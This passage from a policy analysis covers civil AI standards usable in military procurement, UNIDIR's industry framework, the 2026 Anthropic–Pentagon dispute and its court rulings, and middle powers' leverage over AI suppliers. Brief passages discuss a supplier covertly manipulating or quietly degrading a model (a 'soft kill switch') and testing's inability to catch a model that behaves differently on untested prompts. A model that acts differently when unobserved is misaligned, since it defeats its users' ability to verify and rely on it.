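Civilian engineers have already written some of the test methods that NATO and defence ministries lack, though not with weapons in mind. AI companies have tried to limit military use more directly, through the supply terms for their models. In 2026 a dispute over two such terms led the US government to ban one of its main AI suppliers from defence work.

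### What ISO, the IEC and IEEE offer a defence buyer

ISO and the IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. IEEE, the engineers' association, works separately. An army buying target-recognition software could use several of their documents:

| Document | Date | What it offers the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | 2022 | Common ways to measure how often software puts things in the wrong category |
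| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 2023 | Mathematical methods for checking how a neural network copes with changes in its input |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, which an outside auditor can certify |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators |
| IEEE 7009 | 2024 | Methods for designing autonomous systems that fail safely |

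TS 4213 comes closest to the made-up standard described earlier. If two laboratories use its methods to test the same software on the same images, they should report the same error rates. But it includes no test images or pass mark, so a ministry would have to supply both. ISO/IEC 42001 is more like the private security standard, because it covers how a company works rather than how well its software performs.

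In 2024 an IEEE research group also published a framework for human decision-making throughout the life of a military AI system, but it is guidance rather than a standard.

A ministry could make a civil standard binding by writing it into a contract. The contract could require the supplier to measure its system's error rate as TS 4213 describes, on the ministry's own images, and to keep it below 0.5%. The main contractor would then pass the requirement on to its subcontractors. NATO already does something similar with AQAP-2110, a quality standard for its suppliers. AQAP-2110 builds on ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and adds military requirements such as access for government inspectors. NATO could build on ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, since it has much the same structure as ISO 9001.

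### What it costs to take part

A small state joins SC 42 through its national standards body and has the same vote as the United States. Its experts can also lead the committee's work. An expert from Ireland headed the study group on trustworthiness when the committee started in 2018. In many IEEE projects, individuals vote rather than countries, so an Estonian engineer can take part without her government's backing. But large companies can afford to send more engineers.

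The main demand on participants is staff time, because ISO doesn't pay the experts. As an illustration, an expert who spends a day a week on drafts for 46 weeks and attends two week-long meetings would use 56 working days a year, about a quarter of a full-time job. A large software company could easily absorb this, but a ministry with only two AI specialists would lose about an eighth of their combined time. A country could save money by following one or two documents closely and leaving others to its allies.

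Officials also need to know which standards meetings matter. For *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence*, Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues (2024) consulted government agencies, companies and standards experts in Australia and India. They found that policymakers and technologists only partly understood how standards bodies work. They also note that companies try to turn their own practices or patented technology into the standard. A state that sends nobody to these meetings may therefore buy technology built to standards that its suppliers helped write.

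### UNIDIR's framework for industry

The UN is also trying to write guidelines for companies. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a project for firms that work on military AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors. Other contributors chose to stay anonymous, so it is unclear whether any large arms manufacturer is involved.

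The framework will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines. UNIDIR's public description mentions five stages at which a company's decisions matter (design, data, testing, deployment and later support), but it doesn't attach specific duties to them. For target-recognition software, useful duties might include:

- writing down the intended use during design;
- recording where the training images came from;
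- letting an outsider run the tests;
- telling the customer which conditions the tests covered;
- warning the customer before each update.

UNIDIR (2026) was still looking for collaborators on its framework after the summit, and there has been no public sign of a finished text since. Contributors don't have to endorse the framework, whereas the security companies had by this stage signed their code and promised to accept outside oversight. But UNIDIR also wants the framework to show governments what responsible purchasing looks like. If the final wording is precise enough, a ministry could copy it into a tender without waiting for companies to volunteer.

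### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, began supplying US defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

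According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be harmful.

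Pentagon officials objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", and did not want a supplier to be able to veto operations. One official said Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the military called the company in real time to ask for them. Officials also worried that the company might disable or alter a model during a war. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on.

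Both arguments have some merit. A developer probably knows more than its customer about where its model fails, but a commander can't easily plan an operation that depends on a company's permission.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 3 March.

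### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition.

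The technical evidence supported Anthropic's case. Once a Claude model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new model before approving it for use. The government's behaviour was also hard to explain, because a senior official wrote to Anthropic the day after the designation, "I think we are very close here." But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling did not require it to accept the two limits.

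The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was written with hostile states in mind and was meant for suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

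The judges disagreed partly about how much a buyer can learn from testing. Lin noted that the Pentagon had never explained why its own tests would miss a hidden bias. That criticism is fair, but testers can try only some of the possible prompts, and a model could behave differently on the rest. Because this limit applies to every developer's models, it is a weak reason for singling out one company.

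On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic has lost much of its defence business in the meantime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

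### Can a supplier's terms work as a standard?

Anthropic's two limits were closer to a norm than to a technical standard, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see how the military used Claude, so it could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

OpenAI, which reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, chose a limit that is easier to check. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. Its national security chief said this would keep the models out of weapons, since autonomous systems have to run their software on board (Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). OpenAI can see where its software runs, so it should notice a breach. But the limit doesn't prevent a cloud model from helping choose targets. Claude reportedly helped plan strikes on Iran as part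 of the Maven system, which also was not a battlefield device. A drone with a reliable data link could, in principle, also take instructions from a model in the cloud.

A limit in one company's contract is also weak if a competitor will sell without it. Hiebert quotes a researcher who fears a "race to the bottom", in which the military rewards whichever company drops its limits first. The Australia Group addresses a similar problem with its "no undercut" policy, but AI companies have no such arrangement, and one might violate competition law.

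The Pentagon, the largest buyer, has meanwhile imposed its own terms on suppliers. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. American purchasing had helped to spread the private security standard, but in this case it removed suppliers' limits on how their AI could be used.

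A foreign defence ministry therefore shouldn't rely on an American company's terms to limit its own use of AI. The company may drop those terms in its next negotiation and may be unable to see whether anyone follows them. The ministry can put the same limits in its own operating rules and check its own logs. Switching to a European supplier wouldn't solve the problem, because the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems. As Constantin points out, a European company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

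Foreign customers also risk losing the service altogether. In June 2026, a US export control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

Gupta (2026) argues in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that a foreign military customer would have none of the legal protection that Anthropic had. This is slightly overstated, since a foreign government can sue an American company for breach of contract. But the government would probably lose if the company had been obeying an export order, and a ruling two years later would be little help to an army at war.

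Whether a ministry keeps access to a model in a dispute depends largely on how the supplier delivers it. The evidence in California suggests that a developer can't switch off a copy running on systems it doesn't control. A ministry that runs the model on its own computers would lose updates but keep the model, whereas one that uses it through an American cloud service could lose it overnight.

### Middle powers as buyers of American AI

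Three middle powers, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, together supply lithography machines, chip materials and advanced memory that the American AI industry needs. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, proposes using this leverage within Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership. Members would agree on common requirements for testing, documentation and incident reports, and only companies that met them could bid for contracts or join shared projects. South Korea and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica and lead the REAIM summits, so they could connect the two.

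Joint purchasing is the other source of leverage. Brookings calls for Europe, Japan and South Korea to make binding commitments to buy from one another, which would give new suppliers steady income and real operating data. It recommends starting in areas where buyers care more about security and legal control than price, including military equipment maintenance.

Critics of this view think buyers depend on suppliers more than the reverse. Ariga herself compares AI to the F-35 fighter, whose foreign operators rely on software and data that the United States controls. Gupta cites India's Rafale jets. France withheld the source code for important systems, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. She also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier quietly slows a service down or makes it less accurate.

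Building an alternative would be extremely expensive. Five American companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The EU's programme for large AI computing centres aims for about €30 billion in public and private money, roughly 5% of that sum. Even a country that owns its model can still depend on Washington for the hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which develops AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

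The United States could also retaliate. Brookings lists possible measures such as new licence conditions on chips, and advises against using supply chain positions to apply pressure at all. Ariga is more willing to attach conditions to access. The Dutch experience with chip-making machines supports Brookings's caution, since ASML's monopoly didn't free the Netherlands from American pressure. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to partners that described Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it, and it isn't clear whether a shared test for military AI would count as such an initiative.

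Ariga sees the Pentagon's continued use of Claude in Iran after the ban as a sign that even the United States depends on particular suppliers. The United States did depend on Claude for a while, but it replaced Claude in most classified work in about six months because other American companies were ready to supply alternatives. Few middle powers could switch suppliers so quickly.

Five allied ministries probably have enough leverage to get a supplier to let them test its software, but not to impose a limit that Washington opposes. The supplier loses little by letting them all run the same images through the software, and it might lose a joint contract by refusing. The ministries could also ask for some of the contract terms that Gupta proposes, including notice of any important change in a model's accuracy.

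They could check that last promise themselves. Suppose a ministry runs the same 1,000 images through a hosted model every week, and the number of correct answers falls from 950 to 900. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the ministry would know that something had changed, though not whether the supplier had done it deliberately. It could also record response times each week.

The test would warn the ministry about a weaker service but wouldn't restore it. The ministry would also need a fallback, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Allies could test one version together and keep identical copies that no supplier could withdraw. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and many defence ministries would hesitate to put one in a targeting system.
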